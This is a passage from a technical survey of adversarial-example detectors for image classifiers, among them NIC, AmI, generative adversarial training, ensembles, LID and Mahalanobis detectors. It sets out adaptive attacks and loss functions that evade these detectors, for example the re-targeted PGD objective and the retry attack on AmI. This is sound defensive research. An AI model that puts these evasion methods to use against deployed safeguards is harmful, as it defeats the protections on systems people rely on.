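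The provenance channel needs a joint record of two neighbouring layers, which can be enormous. One of their networks has a layer of 802,816 neurons, so a pair of such layers would give about 1.6 million numbers per image. Ma and colleagues shrink the record by adding a small classifier at each layer. They keep the network up to layer l, freeze its weights, attach a new softmax layer with the original labels and train only that. The result, D_l(x), is a list of class probabilities based on the features available at layer l. For each pair of neighbouring layers they join the two lists,

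[ D_l(x), D_{l+1}(x) ]

and fit another one-class support vector machine to the joined lists from normal images. With ten classes, each joined list has only 20 numbers.

Their example is a network that distinguishes birds, bats and dogs. An early layer responds to beaks, wings, teeth, feathers, fur, tails and claws, and the next layer responds to more abstract features, such as having four legs or two wings. On a normal image, the early layer's classifier may mistake a bird for a bat and the next layer's classifier may then label it a bird, so the pair bat-bird occurs, as do bat-bat and dog-dog. The pair dog-bird hardly ever occurs, because few animals with a dog's teeth, fur and tail have two wings. An image that produces this pair gets a low probability.

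A network with R hidden layers therefore has R value checks and R − 1 provenance checks, or 2R − 1 in all, according to *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024). A final one-class support vector machine uses all their outputs to classify the input. A network with ten hidden layers thus needs 20 of these machines, none of which is trained on attacked images.

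The small classifiers make the method practical but lose information. With them, the provenance check records how the likely class changes from one layer to the next instead of which neurons activate which, so it cannot distinguish two quite different activation patterns that suggest the same classes.

Ma and colleagues also add randomness. Before fitting the checks, they transform the activations, typically by scaling them at random and rounding them up or down. Different transformations produce different detectors, and the system can choose among them or combine them when an image arrives. Rounding also leaves an attacker without a useful gradient, because a small change in the input usually doesn't change the rounded value.

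### Results when the attacker ignores the detector

Ma and colleagues tested NIC on 13 networks with 11 attacks, though not every attack suited every network. They made 100 adversarial examples for each combination of attack and network they tested. Seven of the attacks use gradients, including the three versions of Carlini-Wagner. The other four imitate effects such as dirt on a lens, an obstruction or a change in lighting.

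| Images | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.5% to 3.8% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.8% to 4.2% | 91% to 100% |
| ImageNet | 7.2% to 15.9% | 89% to 100% |
| Faces | 2.4% | 100% |

A detector that catches all 100 test examples could still have a true miss rate of up to about 3%. The false positive rates are a bigger problem, because at 15% the system rejects about one normal photograph in seven.

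One of the attacks on faces is a clear example of a provenance violation. The attacker retrains part of the network so that it identifies any face with a certain patch as the actor A.J. Buckley. Ma and colleagues put the patch on a picture of another actor, Mark Pellegrino. The small classifier at layer 17 gave Pellegrino a probability of 87%, but the one at layer 18 gave Buckley 93%. In a typical normal record, the two layers give Pellegrino 89% and 90%.

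NIC was more consistent than the other detectors. On ImageNet, it caught all the images made with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a simple attack that takes a single step along the sign of the gradient. Feature squeezing, which compares the predictions for an image with those for simplified copies of it, caught 43%. A detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how data points are spaced around an input, caught 82%. Both of NIC's channels contributed, with value checks doing better on most dense attacks and provenance checks on most sparse ones.

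Detection depended heavily on the shape of the border, which the kernel determines. On one MNIST network, NIC caught 100% of FGSM images with the radial kernel, 89% with a polynomial one and 22% with a linear one. A designer who chooses a kernel by comparing such figures is using knowledge of attacks, even if the checks train only on normal images.

Aldahdooh and colleagues rebuilt NIC for a comparison of eight detectors, again with attackers who did not know about the detector. On MNIST it caught 99.8% of the examples made with the classifier's weights, and on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, it caught all of them. On CIFAR-10 it caught 79% on average, the best result of the eight, at a false positive rate of 10%. It caught an average of 58% on CIFAR-10 against four attacks that do not need the weights, one of which shifts and rotates the picture. They did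 not tune the support vector machines because NIC takes so much computation, and this may explain part of the difference from the original figures.

Smaller changes were harder for NIC to detect. It caught 97% of CIFAR-10 images that PGD had altered with an L2 limit of 0.5, but only 72% when the limit was 0.25. Aldahdooh and colleagues suggest that the activations and provenance of slightly altered images are sometimes very close to those of normal ones. An attacker who knew nothing about NIC could therefore evade it more often by changing the image less.

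### The designers' adaptive attack

Ma and colleagues then attacked NIC with full knowledge of the classifier and the detector. They extended the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which in outline now minimised

‖x′ − x‖ + Σ ‖a_l(x′) − a_l(x)‖ + Σ ‖D_l(x′) − D_l(x)‖ + c · f(x′)

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one and a_l the activations at layer l, and the sums run over the hidden layers. The second and third terms keep the value and provenance checks from flagging the altered image, and the last steers the classifier toward a wrong label. The rounding steps have no useful gradient, so the attack began with a random search for an image that the detector missed.

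The attack always failed when c was limited to between 0.001 and 1,000,000, a range taken from earlier work. When Ma and colleagues removed the limits, it succeeded 97% of the time on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The successful images on MNIST had an average L2 distance of 3.98. Ma and colleagues describe this as 1.4 times the distortion, relative to the 2.80 that an adaptive attack on feature squeezing had needed, not to an attack on an undefended network. An adversarial example took about one second to make without a detector, 420 seconds with one NIC detector and 1,200 seconds with three that voted.

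The extra distortion needed to get past NIC is the better evidence for it. On CIFAR-10, the successful images were 2.76 from their originals on average, while Carlini and Wagner needed only 0.33 against an undefended network. Ma and colleagues say that people can no longer recognise many of their altered digits, and such images would not count as adversarial examples under a strict limit on the size of the change.

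But these figures show what one attack needed, and a better attack can only lower them. There is reason to think a better one exists, because this attack had two nearly incompatible goals. Suppose the original is a truck and the attacker wants any other label. The second and third terms penalise every departure from the truck's own activations, up to the last hidden layer, while the final term penalises the image for still being classified as a truck. NIC requires only that the activations look normal, so they could resemble a frog's instead of the original truck's.

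A matching attack could therefore keep the early layers close to the truck's and make the later layers resemble those of a real frog. The image would still have to switch from truck to frog at some layer, which provenance checks are meant to detect. However, Ma and colleagues say that these checks work poorly on the first few layers because the features there are so primitive. Switches between some classes are also normal, as in the example of the birds and bats. An attacker might be able to hide the switch in the first few layers or spread it over several layers.

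The longer construction time is weaker protection, since 20 minutes on a desktop computer's processor is no obstacle to someone who needs a single image. Part of that time is also due to the missing gradients, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* had already shown that attackers can often replace those with approximations. Random selection also has a drawback if the attacker can submit an image more than once, since an image that one detector rejects may get past the next.

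A search of the literature found no later adaptive attack on NIC by other researchers, so it is unknown how much a matching attack would reduce the distortion. Ma and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that NIC "is still vulnerable to such adaptive attacks".

Experiments on related detectors suggest that checking more layers does not solve the problem by itself. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tests several detectors that measure distances between hidden-layer representations. An attack aimed at detectors on two layers at once succeeded every time and reduced the detection rate of every parametric detector to 0%. One detector seemed to flag all the adaptive examples when its threshold was set on the same images used to fit it, but that threshold also made it flag 77% of new normal images. The tests did not include NIC, whose provenance checks measure something different.

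### An earlier detector from the same group

A year before NIC, several of its designers published AmI, a detector for face-recognition networks, in *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018). According to *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025), AmI's premise is that accurate predictions should rely on features that people can understand, such as eyes and noses. An attacked image still shows the right person's eyes and nose, so the network's wrong answer must come from something else.

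AmI first looks for the neurons that correspond to each facial feature. Tao and colleagues replaced the nose in one face with noses from other faces and noted which neurons changed by more than the median for their layer. They then put the original nose on other faces and noted which neurons stayed nearly the same. Neurons on both lists are "witnesses" for the nose. AmI makes a copy of the network, strengthens the witnesses in the copy and weakens the other neurons, and rejects an image if the two networks give different names. Across seven attacks, it detected an average of 94% of adversarial images, and it wrongly rejected 9.91% of unaltered ones.

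*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) describes an attack that evades AmI. Carlini chose a wrong name at random, made a high-confidence adversarial example against the original network alone, and checked whether the second network gave the same wrong name. If it didn't, he tried again. The attack always succeeded eventually, changing each colour value by at most 0.01, about a third of the usual limit. AmI flagged 0% of the adversarial examples, a lower rate than for normal faces.

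Carlini calls this attack oblivious because its gradient steps don't take AmI into account, although the attacker does use the detector's output to decide when to stop. The median number of attempts was 25. If every attempt was equally likely to succeed, that median implies a success rate of about 3% per attempt, so AmI stopped about 97% of single attempts. The original 94% and Carlini's 0% are therefore less contradictory than they look, because a detection rate measured on single attempts is a poor guide to how a detector performs against an attacker who can keep trying.

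AmI's results also depended on β, a setting that controls how much the second network strengthens the witnesses. If a witness neuron is five standard deviations above the minimum, the network multiplies its value by 1.23 when β is 60 and by 1.78 when β is 5. In an independent evaluation, *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) found that the original paper never defines β. With the default of 60, AmI detected only 19% of the examples from one patch attack, for which Tao and colleagues had reported 97%. Ma, Ye and Mehnaz could reproduce the published figures exactly, but only by choosing β separately for each attack, with values from 8 to 19, which a defender can't do without knowing which attack is coming.

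Ma, Ye and Mehnaz also set β to 5 and found that AmI then flagged all the Carlini-Wagner examples it had missed at 60. They conclude that AmI is still effective against Carlini's attack, but the experiment doesn't support this. The attacker had selected those images because they fooled the old setting, and nobody repeated the selection against the new one. They also give no false positive rate for the new setting, and stronger amplification might well make the two networks disagree about more normal faces. Changing the operating system or the software library could also affect whether AmI flags an image.

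### Provenance as a graph

Recent methods record more about how activity passes through a network than NIC's pairs of predictions do. They use an inference provenance graph, which has a node for each neuron or group of neurons that an input activates and an edge wherever one contributes to another in a later layer. *DeepProv* (2025) uses these graphs to find neurons and connections to modify when repairing a network. Ben Hmida and Khan (2026), in *NeuroTrace*, use them to detect adversarial examples, and argue that the small classifiers in NIC may add redundant information that hinders detection.

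The graph for a CIFAR-10 image has about 2,330 nodes and 109,000 edges. Each node carries a summary of its activations, including their mean and size, and each edge carries a value based on the network's learned weights. The detector is a graph neural network. It repeatedly combines each node's information with its neighbours', then averages over all the nodes and estimates the probability of an attack. Unlike NIC, it has to train on attacked images as well as normal ones.

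When Ben Hmida and Khan trained and tested the detector on the same attack, it caught between 89% and 99% of CIFAR-10 adversarial examples at a false positive rate of 1%. That rate is much stricter than the one NIC's designers used, but the changes to the images were also much larger, with a limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 brightness levels, compared with the usual 8. In a harder test, they trained the detector on attacks that use the classifier's weights and tested it on attacks that don't, then did the reverse, and accuracy was between 97% and 100%. This suggests that the detector had learned to recognize more than one specific attack, but the figures are consistent with a test set of only 30 attacked and 30 normal images.

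The graphs are slow to compute and large. Ben Hmida and Khan estimate at one point that each CIFAR-10 image takes 15 to 25 milliseconds, but they measured 16 to 21 seconds. They recommend the method for audits and investigations after an incident, where delay matters less. Each graph takes up 5.3 megabytes, about 1,700 times as much as the uncompressed image.

They did not test an attacker who tries to fool the classifier and the graph detector together, and they call such tests a crucial next step. The learned weights are the same for every image, so the activations alone determine which nodes and edges appear in the graph. An altered image that reproduced a normal image's activations would therefore have a normal graph too. The difficulty for the attacker is the same as with NIC, because a small change to the pixels changes the activations in the earliest layers very little.

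## Ensembles with one binary detector per class

Ben Hmida and Khan trained their graph detector on attacked images made in advance, but an attacker can always make new ones. Hosseini and colleagues retrained their detector 25 times on images made to evade it, and the next attack still succeeded. In *GAT*, Xuwang Yin, Soheil Kolouri and Gustavo Rohde describe their method, asymmetrical adversarial training, which includes the attack in every training step. Each step uses PGD to search for images that fool the current detector, then trains the detector to reject them. GAT stands for generative adversarial training, the researchers' later name for the method.

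### The training objective

A single detector for all ten CIFAR-10 classes would have to learn what tampering looks like in general. Yin and colleagues train ten detectors instead, each with a narrower task. The frog detector has to distinguish genuine frogs from pictures of other things that an attacker has altered to pass for frogs. Its output d_k(x) is a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means a genuine member of class k. Training minimises

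average over x outside class k of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(d_k(x + δ), 0) ] + average over x in class k of [ L(d_k(x), 1) ]

The loss L is −ln(d) when the right output is 1 and −ln(1 − d) when it is 0. The second term trains the frog detector to accept normal frogs. On a real frog, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and an output of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69.

The first term trains the detector to reject pictures of everything else, including pictures altered by an attack. Suppose the frog detector gives an unaltered truck an output of 0.02, for a loss of only 0.02. PGD then searches the changes δ within the limit ε and finds a version of the truck with an output of 0.7, for a loss of 1.20. Training uses the altered truck, so the weights change to lower the output for the most frog-like truck that PGD can find. PGD alters only the pictures from outside the class, so the frog detector never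 trains on an altered frog.

In principle, the search could cover fewer images. A system that checks a classifier's label uses the frog detector only when that label is "frog", so the only altered trucks that matter are those the classifier labels as frogs. Yin and colleagues dropped this condition because it complicates the search. The maximum loss over the larger set of images is at least as high, so training that lowers it also limits the loss on the images that matter. Without the condition, the objective no longer depends on the classifier, and the detectors can also work without one.

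### Checking a label or choosing one

The first way to use the detectors is to check the labels an ordinary classifier gives. If the classifier labels a picture "frog", the system runs the frog detector and rejects the picture if the detector's score is below a threshold. Yin and colleagues call this the integrated classifier. It runs two networks on each image, however many classes there are.

The second way, the generative classifier, uses no separate classifier. All ten detectors score the image, the highest score determines the label, and the system rejects the image if that score is too low. If the truck detector's score is 3, the car detector's is 1 and the rest are negative, the label is truck. This takes ten passes for a CIFAR-10 image and would take a thousand for an ImageNet image. On ImageNet photographs, Yin and colleagues trained only a detector for dogs.

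The word "generative" comes from an interpretation of the scores. Let h_k(x) be detector k's logit, from which it computes d_k(x). Yin and colleagues treat it as a measure of how common an image like x is within class k:

p(x | k) = exp(h_k(x)) / Z_k

Here Z_k is the constant that makes the probabilities for class k add up to 1. Nobody can compute it, because that would mean summing over every possible image. If all the Z_k are equal and all classes are equally common, the most probable class is the one with the highest logit. Treating the Z_k as equal is a convenient assumption, since the objective does nothing to make them equal, but the classification rule can be tested without it.

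### Signs of real robustness

Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this method to withstand their attacks, and included it among their thirteen defences because its designers "seemed to have done everything right". It consists of ten ordinary networks, with nothing that would obviously interfere with the gradient. The designers had tested each detector separately and then attacked the whole system with a loss function written for it.

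The separate tests gave no sign that PGD was missing adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, with the usual limit of 8 levels, the airplane detector had an AUC of 92.3% under 40 steps of PGD and 92.0% under 500. Using ten random starting points made almost no difference. The detectors' AUCs ranged from 79% for cats to 96% for cars.

Yin and colleagues also found a case in which training did go wrong. They trained two airplane detectors against ten steps of PGD with a limit of 2 levels, one with steps of half a level and the other with steps of a full level. Under a test attack of ten half-level steps, the detector trained with full-level steps had the higher AUC, 99.7% compared with 98.7%. Under 40 steps of a tenth of a level, its AUC fell to 88.5%, while the other detector's was 98.9%. Training against an attack therefore helps only if the attack is good enough, and a test with a single attack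 may not reveal the problem.

Yin and colleagues also ran the attack almost without limit, starting from random noise and changing it to raise one detector's score as far as possible. This produced recognisable pictures of the detector's class, whereas the same procedure on an adversarially trained classifier could produce unrecognisable images with high scores. They then compared the airplane detector with an ordinary classifier, using changes of equal L2 size. The changes that raised the detector's score produced visible airplanes, while those that raised the classifier's airplane logit had no clear meaning. This suggests that the detector had learned something about how airplanes look, and that large changes, at least, have to make a picture resemble an airplane to score highly.

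The detectors still had trouble with normal CIFAR-10 images. In the generative version, Yin and colleagues had to set the threshold at a logit of −5, or an output of 0.7%, to accept 95% of these images. The system therefore accepts images that its detector scores as almost certainly attacked. On MNIST, the threshold was a logit of 3.6, or 97%. Training with the limit of 8 levels had not converged on CIFAR-10 after 20,000 iterations.

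### A loss that rewarded fooling the wrong detector

The designers' attack on the integrated version had two stages. It first changed the image until the classifier gave a wrong label, and then raised the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the second stage could raise this score without fooling the system. Suppose the threshold is −5 and the classifier now labels an altered truck "frog". The frog detector's score is −9 and the car detector's is −5.5. The attack raises the car detector's score to −3, because it is the higher of the two. But the label is still "frog", so the system uses the frog detector's score and rejects the image. The attack has used part of its limited change to raise a score that the system ignores.

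The attack on the generative version had a similar fault, in that it too raised the highest wrong score but ignored the score of the true class. If the attack raises the car detector's score from 1 to 6 on an image of a truck, and the truck detector's score rises from 3 to 8, the loss has improved by 5 but the label is still truck. Tramèr and colleagues point out that optimizing this loss can fail to produce an adversarial example even with no limit on how much the image may change.

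An obvious repair is to raise the score of whichever detector matches the classifier's current label. That label may switch from frog to cat during the search, though, and the work on the frog detector would then be lost. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this by choosing a target class t in advance and maximising

z_t(x′) − (highest other logit), while this difference is below κ

h_t(x′), once it reaches κ

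where z_t is the classifier's logit for the target and κ is a small margin that makes the wrong label less likely to switch back. The attack does not try to make the classifier more confident than that, because the system ignores its confidence. For the generative version, detector scores replace the classifier's logits in the first line. They ran 100 steps of PGD for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result.

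These are the robust accuracies with rejection on CIFAR-10, at a limit of 8 levels and a 5% false positive rate:

| Use of the detectors | Designers' attack | Each wrong class in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a classifier's label | 30% | 11% |
| Choosing the label | 55% | 37% |

The low figures are easier to reconcile with the respectable AUCs of single detectors given that the attacker can try every wrong class. If each of the nine wrong-class detectors had an 80% chance of rejecting every permitted version of a given truck, and these chances were independent, all nine would reject every version for only 0.8⁹, or 13%, of trucks. The real detectors' failures are probably not independent, but the attacker still needs only one detector to fail.

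The generative version probably does better because the attacker must meet one more condition. In the integrated version, the attacker mainly has to raise the frog detector's score above the threshold, since an ordinary classifier is easy to fool. In the generative version, that score must also exceed the truck detector's. This condition is weaker than it could be because the truck detector was not trained to keep its score high on altered trucks. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that training all the detectors on attacked versions of every image might produce a more robust defence.

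### Weakened but not defeated

Attacks on most of the earlier detectors had reduced detection to almost nothing, but the generative version still handled more than a third of images correctly. Tramèr and colleagues thought it unlikely that a better attack would lower either figure much. Doubling the PGD steps to 200 and using ten random starts reduced accuracy by only one more percentage point. The defence is simple and shows no sign of gradient masking, and its detectors yield recognisable images, as other robust networks do. Their attack was also simple, so it was less likely to contain coding mistakes or waste effort on irrelevant goals.

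This is still experimental evidence, not a proof. Tramèr and colleagues leave it to readers as an exercise to lower the accuracy further, especially for the generative version. The figures may also be slightly too high even for this attack, because Yin and colleagues selected their CIFAR-10 detectors by performance on the test images, and the re-evaluation used the detectors they had released. The final version of *GAT* refers readers to the re-evaluation for a thorough assessment.

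The remaining robustness is less than adversarial training alone provides. Mądry and colleagues' network labelled 45.8% of images correctly under their strongest attack, without refusing any. The generative classifier reached 37%, using ten networks that could refuse images. Its operator can adjust the threshold, which a plain classifier lacks, but on CIFAR-10 at this limit, refusing images did not make up for the weaker training.

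### One norm and one radius

The training objective takes its maximum only over changes within the limit ε, measured in one norm. For the CIFAR-10 detectors that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, the limit was 8 levels per colour value, so the objective did not cover images with even one value changed by more than that.

Some robustness carried over to other attacks. On MNIST, Yin and colleagues trained detectors with an L-infinity limit of 0.3 and attacked them with an L2 limit of 5.0, and the AUC of the first two detectors stayed above 96%. When the attack's L-infinity limit was 0.4, an adversarially trained classifier, also trained at 0.3, mislabelled 94% of the attacked digits, while the generative classifier remained fairly robust. These tests predate the better attack, so the defence is probably less robust than the results indicate.

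The evidence on CIFAR-10 is thinner. The airplane detector had an AUC of 98.1% against an L2 attack, but that attack was limited to a distance of about 0.31. The detector had trained on much larger changes, of up to 8 levels per pixel, which can have an L2 distance of up to 1.74. Yin and colleagues also removed the limit and searched for the smallest L2 change that would get past the generative version at a 5% false positive rate. The search succeeded on practically every image, at an average distance of 1.5, an improvement on the 1.1 that the best earlier detector had required. But 1.5 is less than 1.74, and the designers' own attack had failed on about half of the images when it had to stay within 8 levels. An attacker apparently gains by changing some pixels by more than 8 levels and others by less. Yin and colleagues did not test the extreme case, in which the attacker changes only a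 handful of pixels.

### Ensembles that rely on disagreement

Other ensembles use several networks for the same task and treat disagreement among them as a sign of attack. Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, trained five classifiers together to minimise

J = (average classification loss on normal images) + λ · (average agreement on noisy images)

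The agreement between two members is the dot product of their lists of class probabilities. It is 1 if both are certain of the same class and 0 if they are certain of different ones. The second term penalises agreement on noisy images, even when the shared label is right, to make the members' decision boundaries differ. An image that crosses one boundary should then not cross the others at the same place.

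To measure disagreement on a new image, the system has each member rank the classes, starting at 0 for the most likely, and adds up the ranks for each class. If three members rank frog first and two rank it third, frog's total is 4. The system rejects the image if the lowest total is above a threshold, which was 5 for CIFAR-10.

This detector flagged 4.6% of normal CIFAR-10 images, but also 39% of images with harmless random noise of up to about 5 levels. When Bagnall and colleagues ran a Carlini-Wagner attack on the ensemble's classification, with access to its weights, it flagged 68% of the resulting images and accepted about 30% with a wrong label. An oblivious version of the attack, which made images without these five networks in mind, succeeded more often. The ensemble flagged only 6.4% of those images and mislabelled half of the ones it accepted, so about 47% were accepted with a wrong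 label. The five networks could evidently agree on a wrong answer even for images that weren't designed to fool them.

Bagnall and colleagues also used the basic iterative method, a forerunner of PGD, to attack classification and agreement together. The detection rate was 27%, down from 49% when the attack targeted only classification. But more of the accepted images kept their correct labels, so under both attacks about half of all the images were accepted with a wrong label. An attacker who tried both attacks on every image would succeed more often.

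The main weakness of this training is that random noise rarely resembles an attack. The training does not search for an image of a truck that all five members classify as a frog. Asymmetrical adversarial training does a corresponding search for every detector, which is likely one reason it kept some of its robustness.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked three later ensembles that label every image, and found almost no robustness. The first trained its members to differ in the probabilities they give to the wrong classes. Its reported accuracy was 48% at a limit of about 2.5 levels, under attacks of only ten steps. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%, and taking 250 of those larger steps reduced it to 10%. Adding repeated attempts and a second kind of attack reduced it to 0%. In the second ensemble, each member learned to separate a different random grouping of the classes. The ensemble's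 accuracy at the usual limit fell from a reported 57% to under 5%. The third took a majority vote among networks that stored their numbers at different precisions, and its accuracy fell to 1.5%.

### Adding weak detectors together

Several imperfect detectors can be combined by rejecting an image if any of them fires. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested this with three published detectors. Two were networks trained to distinguish normal from attacked images, one using the pixels and the other an inner layer. The third estimated how common an image's final hidden-layer representation was among those of normal images. An adaptive attack needed an average L2 distance of 0.11 to fool an unprotected CIFAR-10 network and 0.18 when all three detectors were in place, which is about 60% more but still invisible.

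They then made adversarial examples against each detector separately and checked how many also fooled the others:

| Examples made to fool | Also fool the pixel detector | Also fool the inner-layer detector | Also fool the density detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel detector | – | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | – | 92% |
| Density detector | 21% | 18% | – |

Almost every image that fooled either of the trained networks also fooled the density detector, so the density detector added little to the combination. If the three detectors had failed on quite different images, an attacker would have had to find a rare image that fooled all three. Detectors attached to different layers of one network may also fail on many of the same images.

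Components chosen to complement each other did only somewhat better. Feature squeezing, for example, uses two simplified copies of an image. One has fewer colours, to remove small changes to many pixels, and the other is smoothed, to remove large changes to a few. On MNIST, He and colleagues needed an average distance of 4.76 to evade the combination, compared with 3.86 for colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, the distances were 0.60 and 0.95. The combination can hardly be easier to fool than one of its parts, so the attack on colour reduction probably missed smaller changes that would have worked. Colour reduction removes the gradient, and the attack had relied partly on luck.

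The closest of these designs to one detector per class was an ensemble of specialists for MNIST. It has one classifier for all ten digits and 20 specialists for subsets of digits. The subsets were chosen according to which digits attacks most often confuse, but the specialists were trained only on normal images. An image gets full confidence only if every classifier trained on the winning digit votes for that digit. Warren He and colleagues attacked the ensemble by minimising the sum of those classifiers' losses. Every image they tried got a unanimous vote for a randomly chosen wrong digit, at an average distance of 2.50 from the original, which was 81% more than was needed to fool a single classifier.

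## Detectors that measure distance and density in hidden layers

The density detector that Warren He and colleagues combined with two trained networks belongs to a large family of detectors that look for images whose hidden-layer representations lie in unusual places. An altered image of a truck may look normal to a person, but to get the label "frog", its representation has to move away from those of other trucks, and it may not end up near those of real frogs.

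Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) described adversarial examples geometrically in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. Natural images make up a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixel values. Researchers often picture that part as a manifold, a thin curved surface in a much larger space, with a separate piece for each class. A meaningful change, such as turning a truck round, moves an image along the surface. Feinman and colleagues assumed that an attacker's change, which has no such meaning, pushes the image off the surface.

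### Density among images with the same label

Their first measure is a kernel density. If the classifier labels an image x as class t, the detector computes

K(x) = sum over training images x_i of class t of exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖² / σ²)

where φ(x) is the representation at the last hidden layer. With σ set to 1, three training images at distances of 0.5, 1 and 3 contribute 0.78, 0.37 and 0.0001, so only close neighbours matter. If σ is too small, the estimate has gaps between the training images, and if it is too large, everywhere looks equally dense. A low total means that few images of class t have similar representations, and the detector flags the image.

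This works poorly when an altered image lands close to the wrong class, so Feinman and colleagues added a measure of uncertainty. They ran each image through the network 50 times, switching off a random selection of neurons each time (a technique called dropout), and computed

U(x) = average of ‖p‖² − ‖average of p‖²

where p is the list of class probabilities from one run. If every run gives the same list, U is 0. If half the runs are certain of truck and half are certain of frog, U is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

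The two measures failed on different attacks. One attack on CIFAR-10 pushed images well past the decision boundary, and only 4% of them had higher uncertainty than their originals, but 98.8% had lower density. A logistic-regression model using both measures had an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST, 90.2% on SVHN and 85.5% on CIFAR-10, counting images with random noise as normal. On CIFAR-10 the AUC ranged from 72% to 95% depending on the attack. Most of the attacks changed images much more than necessary, and four of the five had an average L2 distance above 2.

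### How quickly neighbours accumulate

Density can miss differences in how a point's neighbours are arranged. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a normal point and an adversarial point with the same number of neighbours, the same average distance to them and the same kernel density. The two points differ in how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance.

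Doubling the radius of a search doubles the number of neighbours if the data lie along a line, quadruples it on a flat surface and multiplies it by eight in a solid. The growth rate therefore gives a dimension for the data around a point, which is the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). If r_1 to r_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate is

LID(x) = −1 / [average over i of ln(r_i / r_k)]

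The estimated local intrinsic dimensionality is 1.7 for neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. For neighbours at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, it is 8.5, because the number of neighbours rises quickly as the radius approaches 4. Xingjun Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have high values. An attack can change every pixel, so it can move an image off the surface in directions in which normal images don't vary, and the image's new neighbours may come from several classes.

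The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detector estimates LID at every layer, usually from an input's 20 nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 normal images, and feeds the estimates to a logistic-regression model. On CIFAR-10, the detector had an AUC of 98.9% against a Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with 91.4% for kernel density. When trained only on a simple one-step attack, it still reached 93.3% against the Carlini-Wagner attack.

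They also added the LID to the objective of the Carlini-Wagner attack, to see whether an attacker could lower it. The attack failed on every image when the detector used all the layers, and on 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images when it used only the layer just before the softmax. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* gives a reason to doubt that these failures show the detector is secure. That version of the attack has no limit on the size of the change, so whenever it fails, the search must have missed an adversarial example that exists. After its own tests, the paper concludes that LID is not an adequate defence. Xingjun Ma and colleagues had proposed LID mainly as a way to study adversarial examples.

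A detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality can fail even when the attacker ignores it. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (2018) reports that the detector was ineffective against high-confidence adversarial examples made on another network, even after it was trained on the same attack at the same confidence.

### Distance from the class means

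Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the search for neighbours with a simple statistical model of each class. They treated the representations of a class as a Gaussian cloud around its mean, μ_c, and assumed that all the clouds have the same shape, described by one covariance matrix Σ. The score is

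M(x) = max over classes c of −(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

The detector's score for an image is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. Mahalanobis distance measures distance relative to how much normal images vary in each direction. The detector flags images with low scores.

Suppose a layer has only two activation values. Frogs have a mean of (0, 0) and trucks a mean of (10, 0). Both values have a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4, so they usually rise and fall together. For an image that differs from a class mean by (a, b), the squared distance works out as

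(5a² − 8ab + 5b²) / 9

| Image | Straight-line distance from frog mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance from frogs | Squared Mahalanobis distance from trucks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, at (3, 3) | 4.2 | 2 | 50.9 | −2 |
| Q, at (2, −2) | 2.8 | 8 | 23.6 | −8 |

Q is closer than P to the frog mean in a straight line, but it is more suspicious because frogs seldom have one value high and the other low. If frogs follow the Gaussian model, 37% of them are more unusual than P and only 2% are more unusual than Q. A threshold of −6 would flag Q, along with about 5% of normal frogs.

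Lee and colleagues computed this score at several layers and added the results with weights learned from normal and attacked images. Before scoring, they also changed each image slightly to raise its score, which helped separate normal images from abnormal ones. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, the AUC against Carlini-Wagner was 95.8%, compared with 82.2% for LID and 55.9% for a combination of kernel density and the classifier's confidence. When they learned the weights using only FGSM as the attack, the AUC against Carlini-Wagner was still 93.9%, but the AUC against DeepFool, another gradient-based attack, fell from 91.6% to 78.1%.

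The 82.2% for LID is well below the 98.9% its designers reported on the same dataset. The two teams used different networks and made their own attacked images, so rankings of these detectors probably depend a good deal on such details. All of these attacks were oblivious, so the results give little evidence of which detector is more secure.

### Training a network or a set of classifiers on the activations

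A detector can also learn the difference between normal and attacked activations without a formula for distance or density. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small sub-network to the classifier. It reads the activations φ_l(x) at an intermediate layer and estimates the probability d that an attacker has altered the image. Training minimises

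average over normal images of −ln(1 − d) + average over attacked images of −ln(d)

The detector generalised to attacks similar to or weaker than the one it was trained on. Metzen and colleagues also designed an attack on both the classifier and the detector at once, and a way to train the detector to counter it.

*Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes a detector built from support vector machines, one for each of several selected layers. If s_l(x) is the output of the machine at layer l, a further step combines the outputs into a single rejection score, and the system refuses the image if

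r(s_1(x), …, s_m(x)) > τ

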